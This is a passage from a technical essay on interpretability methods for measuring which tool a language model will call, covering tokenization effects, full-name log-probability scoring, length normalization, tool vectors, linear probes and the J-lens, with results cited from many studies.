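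Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this matters. They scored 15 models both ways on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 fields, and on five other datasets. Each time, they took the highest-scoring option letter as the model's answer. Some of their results on MMLU:

| Model | Bare letter | Space joined to letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% |
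| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17% | 71.31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |

The joined token gave higher accuracy in all 15 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Most of the gains on MMLU were small (0.1 to 2.5 percentage points), but they moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. The largest gain on any dataset was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text reports that gain on HellaSwag, but its full results show it on TruthfulQA.

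For anyone reading probabilities, the effect on calibration matters at least as much. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its rate of right answers. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues switched to the joined token, the average calibration error in Gemma 3 4B fell from 7.40 to 1.74. It also fell in most of the other models, but it rose in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

They also shuffled the option order five times for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy varied by about one point between the best and worst orders. The space raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points in every order, but its effect was no longer significant when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

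One likely reason the bare letter does worse is the partial token problem. A prompt that ends in a space stops partway through the joined token. The choice of token also matters for attribution, because the two tokens have separate output directions. A researcher who traces the wrong one explains the score of a token that the model would rarely write there.

Number labels avoid the problem in Llama 3.1, because its tokenizer always separates the space from the digit. Accuracy with number labels was 62.21% either way. With some tokenizers, however, a list of more than nine tools will have labels that share a first token, since "10" begins with "1".

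### Names that happen to be single tokens

A researcher can avoid labels by studying only tools whose names are single tokens. People's first names give an idea of how selective that is. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter registration records through 12 tokenizers. The tokenizer for the Aya models had the most single-token names, 20,020 (4%), while DeepSeek's had 4,998 (1%). Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12, so a researcher who wanted the same names for every model would have to discard more than 99% of them.

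The remaining names are far from a random sample. Common names and short names are much more likely to be single tokens, as expected from how tokenizers build their vocabularies. Even in a subset of 7,469 more frequent names, 49.8% of names associated with men were single tokens in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of names associated with women. The figure was 47.2% for names associated with white people and 17.6% for names associated with Black people. Nayeem and Rafiei still found differences between these groups after adjusting for frequency and length.

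Nayeem and Rafiei then examined how models internally process 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one that splits into two or three tokens. They matched the pairs on frequency, length and demographic associations. In settings such as hiring and lending, the models' intermediate layers still scored adjectives systematically differently for the two kinds of name. The researchers don't claim that the splitting caused this, since they couldn't observe how often each name appeared in training. Either way, an experimenter's results from single-token names may not hold for names that split.

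With tools, the selection would probably favour short, general words. The name "search" is plausibly a single token, while issue_refund and delete_account almost certainly aren't. A researcher worried about damage would most want to predict calls like those last two.

Requiring only that the first tokens differ keeps more tools. For example, weather_lookup and news_lookup meet that condition and have separate output directions. The contrast still isn't exact, because unlisted names such as weather_forecast can begin with the same token, and even "search" can continue as "search_web".

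### When a new name changes the choice

If few real names qualify, the researcher has to invent some. But the model reads the new names in its tool list, so renaming the tools changes the task as well as the measurement.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) presents PA-Tool, a method that gives tools names closer to what a model knows from its training, and reports that this improves the model's performance. For instance, PA-Tool renamed a tool called Figlet to ascii_converter. An experimenter who chooses names based on their tokens could also make the task easier or harder without meaning to.

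Wu and colleagues tested an extreme case of renaming by replacing their 15 tool names with tool_00 to tool_14, without changing the descriptions or parameter lists. Accuracy fell from 100% to 80% in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B and from 73% to 47% in the base version, but stayed at 100% in Qwen 3 4B. The new names share a first token, so a first-token reading could not tell them apart, but the drop in accuracy shows that the two Gemma models relied partly on the wording of the original names.

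Less drastic changes to names may have little effect. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) separately varied the names, descriptions and parameter lists of tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. A tool's name had a statistically clear effect in only 6 of 29 estimates. In one task where the tools differed only in their names, the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models picked the first tool in the list in 79% to 96% of trials. Because those tools were otherwise identical, we can't infer from this result how renaming affects a choice between a weather service and a search engine. But it suggests that list order deserves as much care as the names.

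I find these results compatible. An ID like tool_07 removes information the model was using, while a sensible synonym mostly keeps it. But synonyms don't necessarily give the tools different first tokens. *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for agents that analyse satellite data, checks whether agents depend on memorized tool names by replacing only the first word of each name. For example, "get" becomes "access" and "compute" becomes "derive". Every get_ tool becomes an access_ tool, so they all still begin the same way. To make the first tokens differ, the researcher has to put the word that differs at the front.

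### When a controlled setting is enough

Supporters of this approach can reply that an experiment on a mechanism needs a setting where the mechanism works as it does elsewhere, not a representative sample of tools. If the question is how the word "weather" in a request affects the state at the decision position, a tool called weather_lookup may serve as well as get_weather. I think this reply is right for many experiments, but the researcher has to show that the mechanism carries over to other tool names.

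Gong and colleagues tested the call decision outside their controlled pairs. They took the vector from their coding prompts and applied it at the same strength in τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-support conversations in which Qwen3-8B had 16 to 43 tools available. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. The corresponding rates for a random vector of the same length were 1.5% and 0%. So the mechanism exists outside the controlled pairs, but the 100% figures don't transfer. In Qwen3.5-4B, subtraction suppressed 88.4% of calls, while addition produced calls on only 7.5% of the text turns.

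The raw logit would have made the vector look more effective. In the Qwen3-8B conversations, adding the vector raised the marker's logit by 19.42 on average, more than twice the rise in the coding prompts, but 30% of the turns still began with ordinary text.

The argument for renaming the tools is weaker when the researcher wants to know how often a deployed model will issue refunds, since that depends on the real names, their order and the sampling settings. It also fails when the new names change how the model chooses a tool. For example, if letters replace the names, the model has to link each letter to the tool it stands for. This step, called symbol binding, isn't needed in an ordinary tool call.

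Renaming tools can also change when the model has to choose between them. With get_weather and get_news, the model can write "get" first and leave the choice between weather and news for the next token. With weather_lookup and news_lookup, it has to choose at the decision position. If a researcher finds the choice there after renaming, it may be because the new names forced the model to choose that early.

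## The case for scoring the whole name

If four tool names begin with "get", the model may not choose among them until the next token, and a researcher can measure the choice there. Scoring the whole name does this for every tool on the list. It does not require replacing the tool names with invented names or letters, and the prompt stays the same as in normal use.

The probability of a name is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. If the tokenizer splits get_weather into "get" and "_weather", and $e$ stands for the closing quotation mark, then

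$$P(\text{get\_weather}) = p(\text{get}) \cdot p(\text{\_weather} \mid \text{get}) \cdot p(e \mid \text{get\_weather})$$

The product for get_news starts with the same factor, $p(\text{get})$. That factor cancels when we divide one product by the other, so the shared first token doesn't affect the comparison between the two tools.

When comparing get_weather with search, the first token still matters, but the later factors remove the overcount. Their product is $q_a$, the share of the probability of "get" that belongs to get_weather. In the invented example, multiplying by $q_a$ reduces the 0.45 for "get" to 0.20 for get_weather, which is below the 0.35 for search.

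### Computing the score

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each tool, write out the prompt followed by the complete name and the closing quotation mark, and tokenize the whole text. If the tokenizer merges the opening quotation mark with a name, end the shared prompt before that mark and score the mark as part of every name.
2. Run the model on each text. The model computes next-token scores at every position, so one run covers every token of the name. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the model gets a fixed text instead of writing its own.
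3. At the position before each token of the name, apply the softmax and take the log-probability of that token.
4. Add up these log-probabilities, including the one for the closing quotation mark.
5. Turn the sums back into probabilities and divide each by the total over all the candidates.

In symbols, the full-name score of a name with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

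where the last token $a_n$ is the closing mark.

The probabilities before and after step 5 measure different things. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for language models, distinguishes the probability of an answer from its probability given that the model picks one of the options. In the example, search has a probability of 0.35 by the first measure and 0.35/0.80 = 0.44 by the second. The researcher should keep both, because the unnormalized probabilities sum to the coverage, which is 0.80 here.

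Scoring whole names takes slightly more compute than reading one position. A model needs one run per token to write a text but only one run to score it, as Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*. With 15 tools, the model scores 15 short continuations of the same prompt, and the software can process the prompt once and reuse the stored states. The alternative is to let the model write a name and then check the full name, as Wu and colleagues did on lists of real programs, but this produces only one name at a time and no probabilities for the others.

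The researcher can also find the greedy call from the same runs by following the most probable token at each step. In the example, the greedy call is get_weather, although search has the highest full-name score.

### Where a name ends

If the closing mark is left out, a name's score includes the probability of every longer name that begins with it. Psycholinguists have encountered the same mistake with ordinary words. Many tokenizers attach a space to the front of a word, so the tokens of "cat" don't show that the word is over, and the product of their probabilities includes the probability of longer words such as "cattle". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) gives a correction that needs no extra run of the model. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) reassigns the probability of each space to the word before it by adding up the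 probabilities of all the tokens that begin with a space.

A tool call needs the same kind of sum, because the closing quotation mark can merge with the punctuation after it. Suppose that after `get_weather` the model gives a probability of 0.30 to a bare quotation mark and 0.65 to a token that combines the mark with a comma. Both tokens end the name, so their probabilities should be added, giving 0.95. Counting only the bare mark gives `get_weather` less than a third of its actual probability. If `search` ends in the bare mark more often, the comparison between the two tools is also wrong.

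### Dividing by length

Each additional token multiplies a name's probability by at most one, so long names tend to have lower total probabilities than short ones. Designers of multiple-choice tests often correct for this. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that the raw sum of log-probabilities may frequently select the shortest answer. According to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, OpenAI divided the log-probability by the number of tokens when it evaluated GPT-3. The Eleuther LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, can divide by the number of characters instead, since a token count depends on the tokenizer. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, still averages over tokens when scoring answers.

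For tool choice, averaging can reverse the right order. These are the numbers from the example, assuming for simplicity that the closing mark is certain once the name is complete:

| | search | get_weather |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.45 × 0.44 = 0.20 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −1.05 | −1.61 |
| Tokens | 1 | 2 |
| Mean per token | −1.05 | −0.80 |
| Mean per character | −0.17 | −0.15 |

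Both averages put get_weather ahead, though the model calls search more often. The token average also depends on whether the closing mark counts as a token. The model is certain to write the mark, so its log-probability is zero, and counting it leaves the sums unchanged but raises the token counts to two for search and three for get_weather. The means become −0.52 and −0.54, which puts search ahead again.

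Averaging favours names with predictable endings. If a name has a rare first token followed by four nearly certain ones, the average spreads the one low log-probability over five tokens.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tested whether small models choose the right verb form. Some singular verbs had two tokens, while their plurals had one. After the early stages of training, the average token score of the two-token singular was always higher than the score of the one-token plural. A test that uses this average can't show whether the model knows which form is correct, and the paper calls this normalization "too strong".

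Test designers know the right answer and want a score that identifies it, so they can normalize in whichever way works best, although *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that the best choice varies with the dataset and the way the model was trained. This reason to normalize doesn't apply to a researcher reading a tool choice, who wants to know what the model will do. If the model calls the longer name less often because it is longer, that is part of its behaviour, and the plain sum includes it.

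In *Looking Is Not Picking*, a study of why models call the wrong tool, Chen (2026) scored each candidate by the length-normalized log-probability of its name and the opening bracket that follows it, which serves as the closing delimiter in that format. Chen then applied a softmax over the candidates. With only search and get_weather as candidates, and the means of −1.05 and −0.80, this gives get_weather 56%. But when the model in the example calls one of the two, it calls get_weather 36% of the time.

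So Chen's percentages aren't call frequencies, but the main comparison should still hold. Chen strengthened or weakened the model's attention to the description of the correct tool and scored the same names each time. The correct tool's average normalized probability rose from 0.18 at the weakest setting to 0.90 at the strongest. The name lengths didn't change, so length alone can't have caused the rise, although the normalization affects its size.

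### Adding up logits from the first step

Some researchers use all the tokens of a name but read every score at the decision position. For "get_weather", they add the logits of "get" and "_weather" at that position. The logit of "_weather" there measures how strongly the model favours *starting* the name with "_weather". Full-name scoring instead needs the probability of "_weather" after "get", which the model computes one position later.

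The sum of the logits is also an unreliable way to compare names of different lengths. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it raises the sum by 10 for search and by 20 for get_weather. The sum could therefore rank the tools differently for two models that behave identically. Averaging the logits avoids this problem but still reads the later tokens' logits at the wrong position.

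Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring from Logits*, compared four such shortcuts with full decoding, where the model writes its answer and a program matches it to an option. Some of their results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, on tests of common sense (CommonsenseQA) and school science (ARC), were:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Full decoding | 70.7% | 91.7% |
| First token's logit | 32.4% | 37.6% |
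| Last token's logit | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Average of logits | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Sum of logits | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 25.0% |

The sum of logits falls 36.8 points short of full decoding on the first test and 53.0 points short on the second. Adding the later tokens' logits from the wrong position does hardly better than using the first token alone.

The shortcuts did better with some models that had no instruction tuning. For the base version of Mistral 7B v0.3, the sum raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 21.6% to 46.8%. Ma and colleagues observed that this model struggled with the answer format, so the program often couldn't match the model's output to an option.

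These gaps probably overstate the problem for tool calls. Instruction-tuned models often begin with an introductory phrase. In a medical task, Llama 3's answers all opened with words like "Based on the provided information", so the first-step logits didn't come from the position where a name would start. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the prompt ends where the name begins. The models are also old by now, coming from the GPT-2, Flan-T5, Llama 3 and Mistral v0.3 families, with the newest from 2024. The results aren't evidence against full-name scores, because none of the four shortcuts conditions later tokens on earlier ones.

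### The tokenizer still matters

Scoring the full name removes the effect of a shared first token, but the tokenizer still influences the scores. A model may give the same string a different probability depending on whether its tokenizer encodes the string as one token or two.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured the size of this effect using what economists call a regression discontinuity design. Comparing one-token words with split words wouldn't work, because one-token words are more common to begin with. But byte-pair encoding adds tokens in a fixed order and stops at a preset vocabulary size. If that size is 32,000, the last token added and the first one left out have nearly the same frequency, so any sudden drop in probability at the cutoff should come from the split itself.

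Lesci and colleagues trained their own tokenizers and models because developers rarely publish which tokens would have been added to the vocabulary next. For 5,000 candidate tokens around the vocabulary cutoff, they recorded the average log-probability that a model gave to each candidate's characters in held-out text. If a candidate was outside the vocabulary, they multiplied the probabilities of its pieces, as full-name scoring does.

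In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an estimated log-probability of −7.72 and strings just outside had −10.60. The difference of 2.88 means that splitting a string made it about 17 times less probable. In the largest model, with 850 million parameters, the difference was around 1, or a factor of about 2.7. A model with 340 million parameters had a similar difference, and the effect didn't shrink as training went on.

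They also proved that the effect would be zero for a perfect model, one whose probabilities exactly match those of the text it learned from. In such a model, the conditional probabilities of the pieces multiply to the true probability of the string, however the tokenizer splits it. The effect therefore comes from errors the model makes in learning, not from the arithmetic of full-name scoring.

An effect of 1 would matter in the invented example, where the log-probabilities of search and get_weather differ by only 0.56. It's unclear how much of the effect carries over to tool calls. Today's models are far larger than the ones in the experiment, and the strings near the limit were rare ones in ordinary English text. A tool's name is also in the prompt, where the model can copy it.

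Even if the effect carries over in full, the score is still valid as a prediction, because a model that gives a split name less probability writes it less often. The bias becomes a problem when a researcher treats the score as a measure of which tool the model rates as more suitable. Comparing the same two names before and after a prompt change helps, since any constant part of the bias cancels.

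### Several token sequences for one name

A full-name score normally covers only the sequence of tokens that the tokenizer itself would produce. The model can also write get_weather as "get", "_" and "weather", or even letter by letter, and the software that runs the tool would see no difference. The exact probability of a string $s$ is a sum over all its possible token sequences $t$:

$$P(s) = \sum_{t \,\to\, s} p(t)$$

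Models sometimes write a word with an unusual sequence of tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. Sometimes a model put the same word back with different tokens, for example "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable". The instruction to replace the word pushed the models away from its usual token, so this probably happens less often in tool calls.

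The sum quickly becomes harder to compute as names get longer. The name get_weather has 11 characters and can be cut in 10 places, so it has up to 1,024 possible token sequences, or fewer if some of the pieces aren't in the vocabulary. A name of 30 characters has up to 537 million. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

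The usual sequence has nearly all the probability, because models learn from text that the tokenizer has split in the usual way. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova et al., 2023) estimated the full sum by sampling and found that using it changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases. A 0.5% change would move get_weather's −1.61 by less than 0.01. The gap was larger for text with long, complex words, so it may also be larger for long tool names.

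A researcher can check such names without computing the whole sum. Adding the probabilities of any subset of the sequences gives a lower bound on the total. Pohl and colleagues found that much of the remaining probability is on sequences close to the usual one, such as those that split one of its tokens in two. A tool name has only a few of these to add.

If the software accepts several spellings of a name, the researcher needs to score each spelling in full and add the probabilities. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) adds the probabilities of four forms of each word, capitalized or not and with or without a leading space, but it uses only the first token of each form. Adding the forms reduces the undercount, but using only first tokens leaves the overcount, since "get" and "Get" can both begin other names.

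### Synonyms and neutral requests

Full-name scores still suffer from the surface form competition that Holtzman and colleagues described, in which synonyms divide the probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave so little for "Whirlpool bath" that "Puddle" scores higher.

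Their remedy was to divide each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on the science test OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging over tokens raised it to 77.2%. Those models are long out of date, but *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that two phrasings of the same answer can still get different scores in standard tests.

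*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* measures the competition by adding up the probabilities of each option's unlisted synonyms. A tool's score shouldn't include those probabilities, because calls to unlisted names fail.

Holtzman and colleagues' ratio can still be useful for measuring how much a request changes each tool's probability. Suppose the model gives search 0.30 and get_weather 0.05 with a neutral request, and 0.35 and 0.20 with the real one. The real request has made get_weather four times as likely and search only 1.17 times as likely. The ratio shows that the request points strongly to the weather tool, although the model will still call search more often. A researcher who wants to predict the call should therefore use the probabilities themselves. Whether those probabilities can also flag wrong calls is a separate question.

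### Patching a score that spans several positions

The most serious objection concerns causal experiments. Standard activation patching works at a single, fixed token position (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, 2026), whereas a full-name score combines predictions from several.

The intervention and the score can be at different positions, though. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) studies how models that process images read values from bar charts. The answers are numbers that can take several tokens, and the paper scores every token with teacher forcing. It patches states that belong to the image or to words in the prompt, then applies the usual patching formula, with the difference between the two answers' full scores in place of the logit contrast. With this score, the denominator for get_weather and get_news is no longer guaranteed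 to be zero, because the names differ after "get".

Scoring the full name also corrects for last-layer edits that appear to succeed by raising only the probability of "get". That change cancels when the full scores of get_weather and get_news are compared, so the measured effect is zero. This is correct because the edit can't change which of the two tools the model calls.

A single score for the whole name may not show which token an effect acts on. One component may raise the probability of "get", and another may raise the probability of "_weather" after "get". *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes next-token patching, which measures the effect at each step, from joint-token patching, which measures the effect on the whole output. For tool names, it makes sense to report both, and to patch the position of "get" as well as the decision position,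 since the model may choose between weather and news only after writing "get".

Direct logit attribution is harder to adapt. It still works for comparing get_weather with get_news, but one position later than usual. If both names end with near certainty, their full-name contrast equals the logit of "_weather" minus the logit of "_news" at the position of "get", and the two tokens have separate output directions. When get_weather is compared with search, no single position has the whole contrast. The term for "_weather" after "get" has its own softmax denominator, which nothing in the score for search cancels. The researcher therefore loses the simple arithmetic that makes single-token names attractive, because the contrast is no longer a dot product with one hidden state.

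*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows how far one careful study took full-name scoring. It examines sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the small Pythia models in the study for a time score the repeated name, John, above Mary. The main experiments used only single-token names.

To check that this phase didn't depend on the restriction, they built 120 prompts from names of exactly two tokens and summed the log-probabilities of both tokens. At the worst point in the 160-million-parameter model's training, the correct name trailed by 2.255 on average and scored higher in only 7.5% of prompts. By the end of training, it led by 2.848 and scored higher in 93.3%.

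Dahiya and Blondin didn't repeat their patching experiments on the two-token names. They say this would require a separate intervention and scoring protocol, and they limit their causal claims to single-token names.

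## The case for reading the hidden state instead of the vocabulary

The score for a tool's full name combines predictions from several positions. A researcher can instead use a single position by reading the hidden state there without converting it into token scores.

The hidden state in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, and the output direction for "get" is only one direction in that space. If the model has already chosen get_weather before it writes "get", the rest of the state should contain the difference between weather and news, even though both tool names start with the same token. The state can also be read at positions where the next token isn't part of a tool name, such as just before the model starts to reason.

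Some evidence suggests that models represent text well before they write it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that Claude picks a rhyme word before completing the line of poetry, and that one hidden state can contain enough information to predict several later tokens. However, the most detailed evidence on whole words comes from words that models read rather than write.

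### How models rebuild split words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) artificially split words that Llama 2 7B stores as single tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input vector of every token in the model's vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest vector was the original word's in more than 80% of cases, so the hidden state at the last piece usually represented the whole word.

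Words that always take several tokens have no vector of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues copied the state at the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word 64% of the time, so a single vector can hold a word that takes several tokens to write. But for 22.6% of the words, the model didn't write the correct word with the state from any layer.

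In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how a model rebuilds a split word. They measured success by comparing the state for the split word with the state for the same word as one token, using cosine similarity late in the network. Some splits work much better than others. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity reaches 0.94 for "fo" plus "lder" but only 0.51 for "fo" plus "od".

They then copied single components from successful splits into failed ones. When the two words shared their last piece, copying the attention output of the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap. When the words shared their first piece, the same copy closed only 1%, but copying that layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and feed-forward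 parts had these same roles in twelve models, mostly within the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

These findings concern words the model has already read, where the state for the whole word appears at its last token. Busigin and Pinter also used only words that exist as single tokens, which excludes a name like get_weather. The findings make it plausible that the state at the end of get_weather in the tool list represents the whole tool. Attention could carry that information to the decision position, but neither study tests whether it does.

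### Tool vectors

Wu and colleagues read the decision position with what they call tool vectors. The method has four steps and needs no training:

1. Write two or three example requests for each tool.
2. Run the model on each one, with the tool list and the opening of the call in the prompt, and save the hidden state at the decision position.
3. Average the saved states for each tool. The average is that tool's vector.
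4. For a new request, save the state at the same position, compute its cosine similarity with every tool vector, and take the tool with the highest value.

In symbols, with $n$ example states $h_a^{(j)}$ for tool $a$ and a new state $h$:

$$\bar h_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_a^{(j)}, \qquad \cos(h, \bar h_a) = \frac{h \cdot \bar h_a}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert \bar h_a \rVert}$$

Reading the hidden state does not use the tokens in the tool names. The tools get_weather and get_news have separate vectors because people ask for them differently. Comparing a request with 15 tools takes 15 dot products.

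A high cosine means little by itself, because every prompt contains the same tool list, which makes all the states similar. With 200 tools in the list, the average cosine between the vectors of two different tools was 0.96 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.79 in Qwen 3 4B. The reading therefore depends on small differences between high cosines.

Those differences are enough to identify the right tool when the tools are distinct. On the list of 15 tools, readings of Gemma 3 4B's states were right for 29 of 30 new requests, and the one error was a scheduling request classified as a note. Even when Wu and colleagues built the vectors from vague requests such as "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?", 25 or 26 of 30 readings were right in each of three models. In a smaller test with five tools, vectors built from English requests classified requests in seven other languages with 93% to 100% accuracy in Qwen 3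 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 60% to 93% in Gemma 3 4B.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark, is harder. The percentages below show how often the model's written call and the reading from its last-layer state each matched the tool the benchmark lists as correct.

| Model | Written call | Tool-vector reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10% | 82% |
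| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 53% |

The base versions have learned only to continue text, and these two rarely write a correct call, but the right tool is still readable from their hidden states. Wu and colleagues tested whether the call format was the obstacle by writing the opening of the call for the smaller Gemma base models, but this didn't help.

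Among the instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B called the correct tool for 90% of requests, but the reading identified it for only 53%. The reading is therefore a poor predictor of what this model will do, since on at least 37% of requests the model called the correct tool while the reading gave a different one. Two refinements, subtracting the average tool vector first and training a linear classifier on the same examples, each improved accuracy on only one of the five models tested.

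### Tool vectors against the logit lens

Vocabulary readings have more trouble in the middle of the network. Wu and colleagues applied both methods to the same saved states from two base models, using 150 BFCL requests. The logit lens scored only the first tokens of the candidate names. Guessing would be right about 29% of the time.

| Model and layer | Tool vectors | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B base, layer 17 | 51.7% | 34.7% |
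| layer 22 | 42.8% | 32.7% |
| layer 27 | 44.1% | 45.3% |
| layer 33 (last) | 53.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B base, layer 18 | 51.0% | 29.3% |
| layer 23 | 58.6% | 30.0% |
| layer 28 | 61.4% | 28.0% |
| layer 35 (last) | 62.1% | 62.0% |

In Qwen, the lens does no better than guessing at layer 28, where the tool vectors are already about as accurate as they ever get. At the last layer the two methods tie. (Gemma's 53.1% there is well below the 75% in the previous table, so it is safer to compare figures within one run.)

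A likely reason for the gap is that the lens applies a normalization and an output matrix that fit only the final layer. Shared first tokens can't be the main reason, because they would hurt the lens at the last layer too. The comparison also favours the tool vectors, which come from labelled examples at the same layer where they are used, while the lens uses no examples. A lens trained for each layer might do better, but Wu and colleagues didn't try one. The table shows that information about the correct tool is present before the standard lens can detect it, but not that every reading through the vocabulary would fail.

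### Probes trained on the decision to call

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns which direction in the hidden state separates two kinds of examples. Esakkiraja and colleagues used probes to test whether a reasoning model has decided to call a tool before it starts to reason. They ran the tests on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B with two sets of requests, one from the benchmark When2Call and one assembled from parts of BFCL. Some requests need a tool, and others have no suitable tool available.

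They first let each model reason and act, and recorded whether it called a tool. They then saved the hidden state $x$ at nine points, the first just before any reasoning. For each point and each sampled layer, they trained a logistic regression, which learns weights $w$ and predicts the probability of a call as

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}.$$

Each probe was tested on examples left out of its training and evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with a tool call gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the first reasoning token, the best layer's AUROC was over 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and over 0.95 in three.

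At that position, token scores can't be read in the usual way, either as a first-token contrast or as a full-name score, because the next token begins the reasoning and the tool call comes perhaps hundreds of tokens later.

The probe's early prediction isn't final, however. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning agreed over 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

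Esakkiraja and colleagues built a tool-call vector from the early states and added or subtracted it while the model ran, to test whether it causally affects tool calls. At the strongest setting on When2Call, Qwen3-4B started calling a tool on 62% of the requests where it otherwise wouldn't, and stopped on 49% of those where it would. For GLM-Z1-9B the figures were 21% and 11%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed nothing. In one case the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but with the vector added it set the volume to 100. The changed calls show that the direction affects tool calls, but they don't show that the first state had already determined the outcome, because the researchers kept applying the vector throughout the reasoning.

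These probes read whether the model will call a tool, not which one. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, also probe for how risky the next action is. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at once, and train linear probes on those features. A probe on the raw state predicts better, but they prefer features that an auditor can inspect. Their labels come from the correct next action in a dataset, so the probes learn what the task requires, which can differ from what the model is about to do. They also switched off the most important features and measured how the probes' predictions changed, but they acknowledge that this tests the probes and not the model's own choice.

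### From the J-lens to whole concepts

Tool vectors and probes need examples of every category. Other methods look for concepts nobody has listed in advance, starting from the J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026.

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens first translates a middle-layer state into the final layer's format. For each layer, researchers measure how a small change in the state $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ changes the final-layer states at that position and later ones, and average the result over many texts. This gives a matrix, the average Jacobian:

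$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

The token scores are then

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

If $J_\ell$ left every state unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a word the model is likely to write later can score high. But each vocabulary token still gets one score, so "black hole" and "black coffee" both appear as "black".

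Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extend the J-lens to complete phrases with a method called Concept Lens. In their example, Llama 3.1 8B must finish a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and to get there the model should first infer "black hole", which appears nowhere in the prompt. At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens goes on from there:

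1. It takes "black" and other tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible beginnings. The model sees the original prompt and one of these tokens, and completes the phrase. This produces candidates such as "black hole".
2. It puts each candidate $C$ into a fixed carrier prompt, which asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The sentence about Paris is always the same, so differences between the states there come from the candidate.
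3. It subtracts the usual state $\mu_t$ at each of those positions and takes a weighted average, which gives the candidate's vector:

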